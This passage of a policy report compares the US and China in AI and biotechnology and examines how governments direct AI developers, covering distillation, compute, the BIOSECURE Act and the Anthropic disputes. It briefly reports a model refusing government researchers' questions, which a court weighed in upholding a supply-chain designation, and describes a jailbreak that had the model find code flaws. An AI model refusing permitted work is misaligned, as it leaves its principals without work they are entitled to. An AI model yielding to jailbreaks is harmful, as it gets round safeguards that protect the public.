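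A "mixture of experts" model saves compute by using only some of its parts for each word fragment. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time. By the rule of six calculations per parameter, this cuts the computation needed for training by more than 90% compared with using all of them. Researchers in both countries publish methods like this, so competitors can adopt them without repeating all the failed experiments. Knowing that a method works also helps competitors, even without the details. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that it could greatly improve a model by training it to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

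Open weights let Chinese laboratories build on each other's models. They also save their developers' chips, because many users run the models on hardware they own or rent from others. DW describes the "good enough" open models as China's response to the American chip curbs. Giving a model away costs its developer sales, but a company that also owns a cloud business can charge customers for the computing power to run it, as The Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money* explains. This openness may not last, as Alibaba has kept its new Qwen 4 closed, perhaps because it wants to charge for access.

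Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The student model learns from finished answers, so its developer needs less trial and error to find good ones. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation activities" against American models, The Korea Times reports.

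Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation accounts for their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Outsiders have trouble checking, partly because the internet is now full of AI-written text, and a model trained on it can end up resembling another model without anyone intending it. Distillation also wouldn't explain the savings from designs like mixture of experts. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. American companies restrict their models' help with such tasks, so a model trained on their output would have fewer answers to learn from. But a model whose developer lacked chips and specialised data might have the same weakness.

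If distillation matters a great deal, Chinese progress should slow as American companies get better at preventing it. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and American developers increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning. But the new US rule on rented chips came a month later, so any slowdown will be hard to attribute to these defences alone. Z.ai has already delayed releases because it has fewer chips, according to Reuters reporting cited by Tom's Hardware.

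### Equal models, unequal workforces

The gap between American and Chinese AI depends partly on how many copies of a model each country can run, which benchmarks don't measure. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to remote employees, with the supply of chips limiting how many a country can have. Suppose each agent needs the computing power of one H100 chip, and each country uses half its chips for agents. The United States could then run about 15 million agents and China about 2.3 million. Even if the Chinese agents were just as good, together they would do less than a sixth as much work.

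More efficient Chinese models would narrow this gap. If a Chinese agent needed half as much computing power as an American one for the same task, the American advantage would fall from about six and a half to one to a little over three to one. Price differences may reflect an even bigger saving, though prices also depend on profit margins. AISI calculates that a long simulated cyberattack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost anywhere from 53% less to 41% more, depending on the benchmark, than GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper American model of similar ability.

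### Which gap matters

If AI can rapidly improve itself, the lead in the best models and the chips for running research matter most. Published scores could then mislead, because a laboratory might keep its strongest model for its own work.

For cyber operations, governments need to know how well models do on the longest and hardest tasks, and how many agents they can run. The lag is also roughly how long defenders have to fix weaknesses before similar abilities appear in models that anyone can download.

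Total compute is a better guide to economic growth, because it limits how much work AI can do. Revenue is a rougher guide, because a Chinese company that charges a tenth as much for the same service will look small even if its customers benefit just as much. Under Ding's theory, robots, digitised workplaces and ordinary engineers matter more than any of this, and a factory may do well with a model that is eight months old. If Ding is right, China would be weakest in its offices and the United States in its factories.

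The American lead matters to people who fear losing control of AI because it determines how long the United States could slow down without being overtaken. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

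## The parallel contest in biotechnology

China is much closer to the United States in biotechnology than in computing power, and in some kinds of work it may be ahead. Western drugmakers buy more and more of their new medicines from Chinese inventors, and American companies pay Chinese contractors to test and manufacture their own drugs. Both governments proposed new restrictions on these ties in October 2026 but left most licensing deals alone.

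### What the two countries are competing for

New medicines bring in the most money. A company that has found a promising drug but can't afford the later trials often licenses it to a larger one, which pays for the right to develop and sell it. Licences for drugs invented in China were worth about $136 billion in 2025, according to The Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). *Record Chinese biotech out-licensing meets rising US scrutiny* (Li, 2026) reported that these licences were at a record level in July 2026.

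Totals like these usually include payments that the inventor gets only if the drug succeeds. In 2022 the American company Summit licensed a cancer drug from Akeso, in Guangdong, for $500 million up front and up to $5 billion altogether. If every deal in 2025 had paid the same share up front, Chinese companies would have received less than $14 billion at signing. But Akeso's drug did well in a Chinese trial. Lung cancer patients who took it went about 11 months before their disease got worse, compared with about 6 months for those on Merck's Keytruda, the world's best-selling medicine.

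China listed more than 7,000 clinical trials in 2024 and the United States about 6,000, according to the data company GlobalData. Europe has lost ground to both. Its share of the world's commercial trials fell from 22% in 2013 to 12% in 2023, according to EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade body. Trial counts are a weak measure of quality, because a small trial of a near-copy of an existing drug counts as much as a large trial of a new kind of drug.

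Governments also want the factories that make medicines. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) to advise it, and its *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) claims that the United States imports up to 90% of its most common medicines, such as ibuprofen, from China. That can only be true of particular old drugs. USP, which sets quality standards for American medicines, estimated that China made about 8% by volume of the active ingredients in US prescription drugs in 2024, against 35% for India and 18% for the European Union. But Indian factories buy many of their starting chemicals from China, so the real dependence is greater than 8%, though nobody has measured it well.

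Biomanufacturing, which makes products in living cells rather than by conventional chemistry, could bring some of this work back to the United States. NSCEB thinks it could supply up to half the drugs that American regulators consider essential.

Genetic data helps researchers find the causes of disease. Reading a human genome cost hundreds of millions of dollars in the early 2000s and now costs less than $1,000. The American company Illumina long dominated the market for sequencers, the machines that read genomes, but China has its own maker, MGI. In March 2025, during a tariff dispute, Beijing barred Illumina from selling sequencers in China, but Chinese laboratories could still buy them from MGI.

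More than 90% of American soybeans, corn and cotton come from plants improved with biotechnology. A Chinese state company entered the same business in 2017 by buying Syngenta, the Swiss seed and pesticide maker. The United States leads research on microbes that could replace chemical fertiliser but isn't ready to manufacture them in quantity, according to The Legal 500's *NSCEB Publishes Paper On How Biotechnology Can Secure America’s Fertilizer Supply* (2026). Engineers are also designing proteins that extract rare earths from mining waste. If this works cheaply on a large scale, it would weaken China's control over rare earth supplies, which is one of Beijing's best bargaining tools.

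The most plausible military uses are mundane, such as growing the chemicals for munitions at home or carrying synthetic blood that needs no refrigeration. NSCEB also warns of genetically enhanced Chinese "super-soldiers". This is much more speculative, because thousands of genes each have a small effect on traits such as intelligence, and an edited embryo would take about eighteen years to reach military age.

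### How China caught up

Chinese regulators used to take so long to approve trials that companies often tested their drugs elsewhere first. Beijing began to reform the system in 2015, and since 2018 a company has been able to start a trial if the regulator doesn't object within 60 working days. Chinese hospitals can also run small early studies under lighter rules, and they have many patients to recruit. A Chinese start-up may therefore know whether its drug works in people while an American competitor is still preparing its application.

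Contract research firms made it cheaper to start a biotech company. They do chemistry, testing and manufacturing for other companies, so an inventor doesn't need a laboratory for every step. Li Ge, a chemist who had trained and worked in the United States, co-founded China's largest such firm, WuXi AppTec, in 2000. By 2023 it had 38,000 employees and almost $6 billion in revenue, most of it from American customers.

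Other returning scientists started drug companies. Wang Xiaodong, a biochemist who had made his name in Texas, co-founded BeiGene, which in 2019 won the first US approval for a cancer drug developed in China. BeiGene, China's best-known success, has since changed its name to BeOne and moved its legal home to Switzerland, so it no longer counts as Chinese by headquarters.

The Chinese state paid for much of the growth through research grants, science parks and investment funds. NSCEB says China's spending on drug research rose 400-fold over a decade. That would mean growth of about 82% a year, which is hard to believe unless the starting figure was tiny or left out a lot of spending. National Law Review's *NSCEB Assesses Future U.S.-China Biotechnology Competition* reports that the commission, in a later paper, attributed China's position to policies built on "non-market practices and brute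 force economics". Subsidies and stolen trade secrets fit that description, but a faster trial system doesn't, and Washington is now trying to copy it. In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to keep early trials in the United States. The agency also chose seven companies for a programme to help new American drug factories open sooner, according to National Law Review's *2 Tracks, 1 Enterprise Strategy*.

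The United States has also weakened itself. NSCEB finished its research before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars of biomedical funding at leading universities and pushed out a quarter of the FDA's staff, according to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns*. If American biotechnology declines over the next few years, it will be hard to separate the effects of these cuts from those of Chinese competition.

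### Who depends on whom

American drugmakers would have great trouble leaving their Chinese contractors. BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association, surveyed 124 companies in 2024 and found that 79% had at least one contract or product with a Chinese manufacturer. More than half thought moving production of a drug already on sale could take two to eight years, according to The Legal 500. The new manufacturer has to learn the process, make test batches and pass an FDA review. Spare capacity is also scarce. In a 2026 survey, 49% of respondents had difficulty finding a contractor with capacity to produce drugs in mammalian cells, up from 39% in 2024.

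Chinese companies need American customers just as badly. The United States spends more on medicines than any other country, so a Chinese inventor who can't sell there loses the best market for a new drug. WuXi AppTec earned about two-thirds of its revenue from US customers in the first quarter of 2025. Many Chinese factories also use bioreactors and filters from American and European suppliers, such as Germany's Sartorius, though Chinese substitutes are improving.

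NSCEB worries that this exchange is becoming less equal. It analysed 57 licensing deals from January 2023 to October 2026 and found that Western companies were buying drugs earlier, often before any tests in people (Bettelheim, 2026, *New alarm over China controlling drug supply chains*). The Chinese partner then gains cash, which it can put into more research, and experience of developing and selling a drug. The commission thinks China used know-how from foreign partners in the same way in the car and chemical industries before it came to control those markets.

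An American company that buys a Chinese drug may avoid years of failed experiments, and American patients may get the medicine sooner. The deal hurts American scientists whose start-ups would have sold a competing drug. Whether the country as a whole loses depends on how many of those start-ups close, which a study of licensing deals can't show. American biotechnology companies are also selling themselves to larger firms more often, and the advisory firm Locust Walk thinks this partly makes up for China's lead in licensing, according to BioSpace's *US explores China biotech restrictions, exempts licensing deals*.

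### What the commission proposed and what Congress adopted

In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) told Congress that the United States had three years to act or might never catch up. It asked for at least $15 billion over five years, a biotechnology office in the White House, a network of factories where companies could test large-scale production, and limits on Chinese suppliers and on American investment in China. It summed up the strategy as making America innovate faster and slowing China down.

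Congress has adopted much of the commission's advice. By NSCEB's own count (2026), the president had signed 26 provisions by August 2026 that reflected it in full or in part, though many are small. The National Biotechnology Initiative Act, the main proposal for a White House office, has been before Congress since April 2025, and supporters have tried to attach it to the next defence bill. In June 2026 the United States still had no national biotechnology strategy, while China had put the field in its new five-year plan, according to NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China* (2026). The commission closes in January 2027, more than a year before the three-year deadline it set.

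### How the BIOSECURE Act works

The best-known measure to come out of this debate is the BIOSECURE Act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as section 851 of the defence act for fiscal 2026. Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026) explains that it restricts what federal money can pay for. Federal agencies will not be able to buy equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern", or give a contract to anyone who would use such equipment or services to carry it out. Federal grants and loans can't pay for them either. A university could not spend a federal grant on a listed company's DNA sequencer, but it could still buy one with private money. The law also protects drugmakers' access to Medicaid and part of Medicare, the big public health insurance programmes, even if a listed contractor made the drug.

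Nothing is banned yet. Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025) sets out the steps, and if officials use all the time they have, the dates work out as follows:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| The White House budget office publishes its first list of companies | 18 December 2026 |
| It issues guidance on the list | mid-June 2027 |
| Officials rewrite the federal purchasing rules | mid-June 2028 |
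| The ban starts for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | mid-August 2028 |
| The ban starts for other listed companies | mid-September 2028 |

Some existing contracts could continue until about 2033.

The Pentagon added WuXi AppTec to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026. Serebrov's *Wuxi Apptec insists it's 'not a Chinese military company'* reports that the company called the decision "mistaken and baseless" and sued three days later. On 7 August a federal judge blocked the listing. The Pentagon had relied on the mistaken belief that a state aviation fund owned 5.32% of WuXi. National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update* explains that the fund had invested 5.32% of its own money in WuXi and owned about 0.001% of the company. The Pentagon removed WuXi from the list in November.

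WuXi could be back on a blacklist within weeks. The budget office can name a company that isn't on the Pentagon's list if it finds that the company acts for a hostile government and threatens national security. The court case also showed that a listing can do damage long before any ban, since customers cancelled contracts with WuXi within weeks of the June announcement. Analysts had expected Chinese firms' low costs to keep Western drugmakers working with them, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Chinese pharmaceutical firms’ cost advantages trump Pentagon blacklist*. Chinese state media object to the whole approach, for example in China Daily's *Washington weaponizing blacklist by targeting biotech* (2026).

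### Two proposals in one week

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed to stop Chinese companies from selling foreigners their basic methods for making cell therapies, gene therapies, and drugs that use short pieces of RNA to switch off genes. A Chinese company could license such a method to an American one but would have to keep ownership of it, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls*. Exporters already have to register these technologies while the government considers comments. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reason that China used to import technology and now has some worth protecting.

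Six days later the US Treasury proposed to ban American investment in most Chinese biotechnology companies. Under the proposal, an American fund couldn't buy shares in a Shanghai start-up or form a joint venture with it. But Pfizer could still license the start-up's drug if the deal didn't include a stake in the company (Arnold & Porter, *U.S. Treasury Department And China’s MOFCOM Propose Restrictions On Biotechnology Transactions*, 2026). Comments are due on 7 December. The Treasury has admitted that restrictions could harm national security if they damage public health or American companies, and it may narrow the rule. A separate bill in Congress would extend government screening to licensing.

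Each government is trying to withhold what it thinks the other would use against it, while letting the most profitable trade continue. The American rule would cut off money that Chinese start-ups can probably find elsewhere, including from Western companies that license their drugs. It might hurt American investors, who would lose a share in the profits, more than it hurts the start-ups.

### Rules on genetic data

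Both countries also restrict who can use their citizens' DNA. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 generally forbids Americans to give Chinese companies or the Chinese government access to the genomes of more than 100 Americans. For some other molecular data, such as protein measurements, the threshold is 1,000 people. The rule applies even if names are removed, because a genome can identify a person and their relatives. It has exceptions for regulated drug trials. In September 2026 members of Congress introduced two bills to protect genetic databases and biotechnology facilities from attack, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*.

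American officials fear blackmail, surveillance and perhaps weapons research. NSCEB accuses China of already using genetic surveillance to identify and control Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region. China denies abusing them.

Beijing has similar worries about foreign access to Chinese genetic data. Under regulations that took effect in 2019, foreign organisations need a Chinese partner to collect Chinese genetic samples in China. Rules added in 2023 require a security review before anyone sends abroad the genome sequences of more than 500 people. China can therefore keep its data at home while its researchers use public databases elsewhere, though Washington has started to close some of those to them. Scientists on both sides lose out, because genetic risks differ between populations and a study of one may miss causes of disease that are common in another.

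### Models, laboratories and data

AI makes this data more valuable. A genome model learns to predict the next letter in a stretch of DNA, much as a language model predicts the next word. It can then estimate whether a mutation is harmful or suggest new sequences. In 2025, the Arc Institute in California and Nvidia released Evo 2, a genome model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, by the rule of six calculations per parameter for each letter. Ten thousand H100s, a tiny part of what Chinese companies can use, could do that in about a week.

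Chip controls are therefore a poor way to keep China from building such models. BioMap, founded by the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Baidu, has already trained a biological model with more than 100 billion parameters. General-purpose models that plan experiments and read the scientific literature need more compute, so the United States probably has a larger advantage in those.

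Good data is harder to get. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures that scientists had mostly worked out one at a time over decades. Anyone can download it, including researchers in China. A country can gain a more lasting advantage from results that others can't see, such as drug companies' records of molecules that failed. A country can also produce new data faster. In an automated laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the results help the software choose the next one. The US National Science Foundation is spending $400 million on a network of such laboratories that researchers can use remotely, according to NSCEB. A bill before Congress would give American scientists a single point of access to the government's biological data. In January 2025 the United States also began to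 require export licences for some advanced machines that analyse cells and proteins, partly because their output could train AI models.

Insilico Medicine, which does much of its research in Hong Kong and mainland China, has one of the best results so far from AI drug design. It used AI to choose a biological target for treating a lung-scarring disease and to design a drug that acts on that target. In a trial of 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. Fewer than twenty patients took that dose, so larger trials could easily give a different result.

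### Engineered pandemics and the missing inspectors

The United States and China both have reason to prevent an engineered pandemic, because a contagious disease released in one would soon reach the other. Some of their policies already overlap. China's October proposal would ban exports of certain techniques for modifying pathogens, with none of the exceptions it allows for drugs. NSCEB (2026) reports support in Washington for requiring synthetic DNA companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The commission also recommends working with China on safety standards "where prudent".

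The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 and forbids states to develop or stockpile biological weapons. The treaty has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where either country can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union helped to launch the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which gives governments a reason not to rely on signatures alone.

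Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that visits wouldn't catch a determined cheat and could expose companies' secrets. The first objection is serious, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment. China has called for new talks on inspections and demands explanations of American military laboratories abroad, while American officials say they can't be sure that China ended its past weapons programme. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he didn't explain how it would work.

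Defensive research increases the suspicion, because scientists may need to study a dangerous virus to make a vaccine against it, and a foreign intelligence agency that learns of the work has to guess its purpose. Sharing outbreak reports and DNA-screening standards would be easier than agreeing on inspections, and would reduce the danger from terrorists and accidents even if neither government trusted the other's military.

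### Why denial works less well than in chips

Biotechnology has no equivalent of ASML's lithography machines. Companies in several countries make sequencers, bioreactors and laboratory chemicals, and a skilled team can often do without its preferred supplier. A drug's patent also has to describe the invention in enough detail for other experts to make it. Cell therapies and other complex treatments are harder to copy because much of the skill lies in manufacturing them. That may be why Beijing chose to protect them.

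NSCEB imagines a Chinese drug that effectively cures cancer, which Beijing withholds from Americans during a crisis over Taiwan. Patients who depended on supplies from China would suffer, but American companies could start making many kinds of drug themselves within a few years, and Washington could override the patent. A buyer can reduce the danger beforehand by negotiating a licence that requires a second factory outside China. Old, cheap medicines may be a bigger problem than a new cancer drug, because they earn too little for anyone to build a spare factory.

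China's leverage would therefore be strongest in the first months of a crisis, as it is with gallium. The American threat to exclude Chinese companies from the world's richest drug market would work more slowly, but its effects could last longer. Coming second is also less of a disadvantage than it might be in AI. A second good drug for the same disease can still earn billions, and patients benefit whichever country invented the first.

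Washington would need far more help from its allies to hold China back in biotechnology than it needed for lithography. In *Allies in Innovation*, Rostoum (2026) proposes that the United States and Europe pool talent, capital and research to stop China from dominating the field. European companies could supply much of the equipment and manufacturing that American firms now buy from China. But the British company AstraZeneca is among those making deals with Chinese inventors. It would have to give up promising drugs that any competitor outside the agreement could still buy.

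## Whether governments can direct the companies that build AI

A government that wants to use a frontier model, keep it from a rival or make it safer needs a company's help, and the company may refuse. The companies that build AI are in much the same position as AstraZeneca, which answers to its shareholders rather than to a Western alliance against Chinese biotechnology.

### Who owns the computing power

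Five American technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Everyone else, including every government, owned the remaining 29%. Epoch's records miss some owners, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The US government has large computers, but they are small by the AI industry's standards. El Capitan, which the Energy Department uses mainly for nuclear weapons research, has about 44,500 AMD processors, each with roughly the rated performance of an H100. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 27 times as much computing power. Based on its rated performance, El Capitan could still train the hypothetical trillion-parameter model from the first section in about eleven weeks, if the weapons scientists gave up the whole machine. The government would have more trouble finding people who know how to train such a model, and chips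 for the experiments needed beforehand.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from the big cloud companies, so a government could also put pressure on a developer through those companies. The November 2026 rule on rented chips puts this kind of pressure on Chinese customers, but American developers face no equivalent rule.

### Export law and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). American export law treats giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed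 export".

Chatbot companies don't usually ask users their nationality. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they now need to check users' nationality.

Officials didn't explain their concern in the letter. Anthropic believed they had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards normally prevent. In the example the company reviewed, a user asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them too. The company has an interest in describing the episode this way, and outsiders can't compare its account with the government's evidence.

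On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, ending the restriction after 18 days, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. In return, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against hacking and to cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026).

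Washington can therefore take a popular model off the market within hours and bargain over its return. But the order left Anthropic's American employees free to work on both models. Export law would do little to stop a company from training a dangerous system with an all-American staff and using it only in its own offices. Anthropic complied at once and the government soon withdrew the order, so the courts haven't settled how far this power goes.

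### Procurement and the dispute over military uses

The Defense Department began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In early 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department make its contractors stop using the company's products too.

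Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each separately. One law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) struck down the designation under that law. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and noted that they had kept seeking a contract with the company they had labeled a sabotage risk.

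According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the other law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under this law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government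 no longer claimed the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery.

The ruling may let the government exclude any American supplier whose terms conflict with its plans, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

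The next day, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports in Romanian. Anthropic claims the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but a company that can raise that much from investors can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon can also manage without Anthropic, because other developers want its money. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department the same week Anthropic's talks broke down.

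### The Defense Production Act and a new Manhattan Project

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the US president make companies put government orders ahead of other customers' and hand over information about their industry. In 2023 President Biden used it to require reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Trump cancelled that requirement on his first day back in office.

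In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its two limits. As Judge Lin observed, using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling the company a threat to it. Hegseth didn't carry out his threat, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. The government could argue that it was ordering an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that a model trained to refuse certain tasks is a different product from one that performs them, and that the act doesn't let officials redesign what a company sells.

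Investment review gives the government less influence over what a laboratory does. An interagency committee can block a foreign purchase of an American company, and rules in force since January 2025 restrict American investment in Chinese AI. Neither power helps the government direct an American laboratory that raises its money at home.

Some Americans want the government to lead AI development. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a new Manhattan Project, in which Congress would fund long-term contracts with AI and cloud companies and the Pentagon would give their supplies priority under the Defense Production Act. The commission didn't propose nationalising the laboratories.

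The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Goldman Sachs expected the five largest American technology companies to invest more than twenty times that in 2026 alone. The US government also didn't have to displace an existing atomic bomb industry in 1942. Trump's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, is much more modest than the Manhattan Project, though the White House compared the two at the launch. It connects the Energy Department's laboratories, data and supercomputers for scientific research, with AI companies as partners.

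### Voluntary reviews and the White House accord

The US government gets most of its access to new models by agreement. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release if the developer agrees, Newsday reported. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued its compulsory order against Anthropic.

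In August, officials and the largest companies met at the White House to settle how these reviews would work, but the government kept the resulting framework private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A small developer that wasn't at the meeting can hardly prepare for a review without knowing the rules.

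On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each is also to hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee receive the reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

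The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. The government doesn't appoint the auditors, and the companies haven't agreed on a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and much of the testing method. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five biggest owners of AI compute, didn't sign.

### How China directs its companies

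Chinese officials have more ways to influence a company, and they can often do so with a phone call. The Communist Party expects every organisation with at least three party members, including private companies, to have a party branch. The state also buys small stakes in companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A 2017 law requires all organisations to assist the intelligence services.

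Since August 2023, a developer has had to register a chatbot with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, before offering it to the Chinese public. Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer writes at least 2,000 test questions, many about politically sensitive subjects. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it isn't supposed to answer. The registration rules don't cover models a company uses only internally, so they are much better suited to controlling what the public reads than to catching a dangerous system in a laboratory.

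Beijing also tells companies which chips to buy. In 2025 officials reportedly told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering one of the chips Nvidia makes for China, and told state-funded data centres to use Chinese processors. They also reportedly advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. When Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, Beijing opened a review and in April 2026 ordered the companies to undo the deal, even though Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore.

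Manus's founders had wanted to sell, and other Chinese companies also want things the government opposes. Many prefer Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Beijing promotes open-source AI, but Alibaba has kept its Qwen 4 model closed. Companies can also get rules softened. A draft rule from the Cyberspace Administration in April 2023 would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was truthful. After companies and scholars objected that nobody could do this with billions of web pages, the final version required only that developers take effective steps to improve the data.

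The Chinese government can overrule any of these companies, but doing so can harm the industry. In November 2020 it stopped the finance company Ant from selling about $37 billion of shares, two days before trading was to begin, and then spent two years disciplining the big internet companies. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's argument that Beijing used this campaign to push those companies towards core technologies such as AI. The crackdown also frightened investors. Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of it, and founders learned to register their next company abroad.

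### How companies use the race

American companies have learned that appealing to the race with China works well in Washington. A draft of Trump's June order would have given the government 90 days to review a new model. Trump had worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead. He delayed signing the order after objections from the industry and the investor David Sacks, then signed a version that allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

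A review before release mainly delays sales, because the developer can keep using the model for its own research in the meantime. So although ninety days would be most of a four-month lead, a government worried about the race could have kept the longer review without giving up much of its lead in research.

OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", Abiri reports. The company argued in the same submission that the United States would lose the race if its companies couldn't train on copyrighted works. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws also warned of losing to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban that year, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

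Companies disagree about whether selling chips to China helps the United States compete with it. Nvidia argues that America wins if China depends on American chips, while Anthropic, which sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers, argues for withholding them so that America wins. In an April 2026 paper cited by Rendall and colleagues, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues describe technology companies as "power brokers" in the US-China race.

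The companies' arguments are self-interested but may still be right. The companies know their systems better than any ministry does, and following fifty different state laws would be expensive. The Fable order also shows why developers fear vague powers. Anthropic argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, they would stop nearly all new releases. The company says it would accept a law that let the government block unsafe models through a clear and fair process based on technical facts.

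Abiri replies that good rules can help innovation, and that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. The comparison is limited because carmakers had years to adapt, while AI developers release new models every few months. He argues more convincingly that weakening safety rules brings little advantage if rivals catch up within months anyway.

### What each government could do within a week

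If an American company trained a model that could help people make biological weapons and planned to publish its parameters, the Commerce Department could forbid the company to give foreigners access, as it did with Fable. The department would have to act before publication, because export law generally exempts information that is already public. The company could ask a judge to suspend the order. Even if it gave up the release, officials would have no clear legal power to stop it from training a stronger model.

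Chinese officials could summon a Chinese AI company's founders, bar them from leaving the country and cancel a model's release, all within a day. A court would be unlikely to help the founders. But someone would first have to tell the officials what the model could do, because they wouldn't learn this from the registration system.

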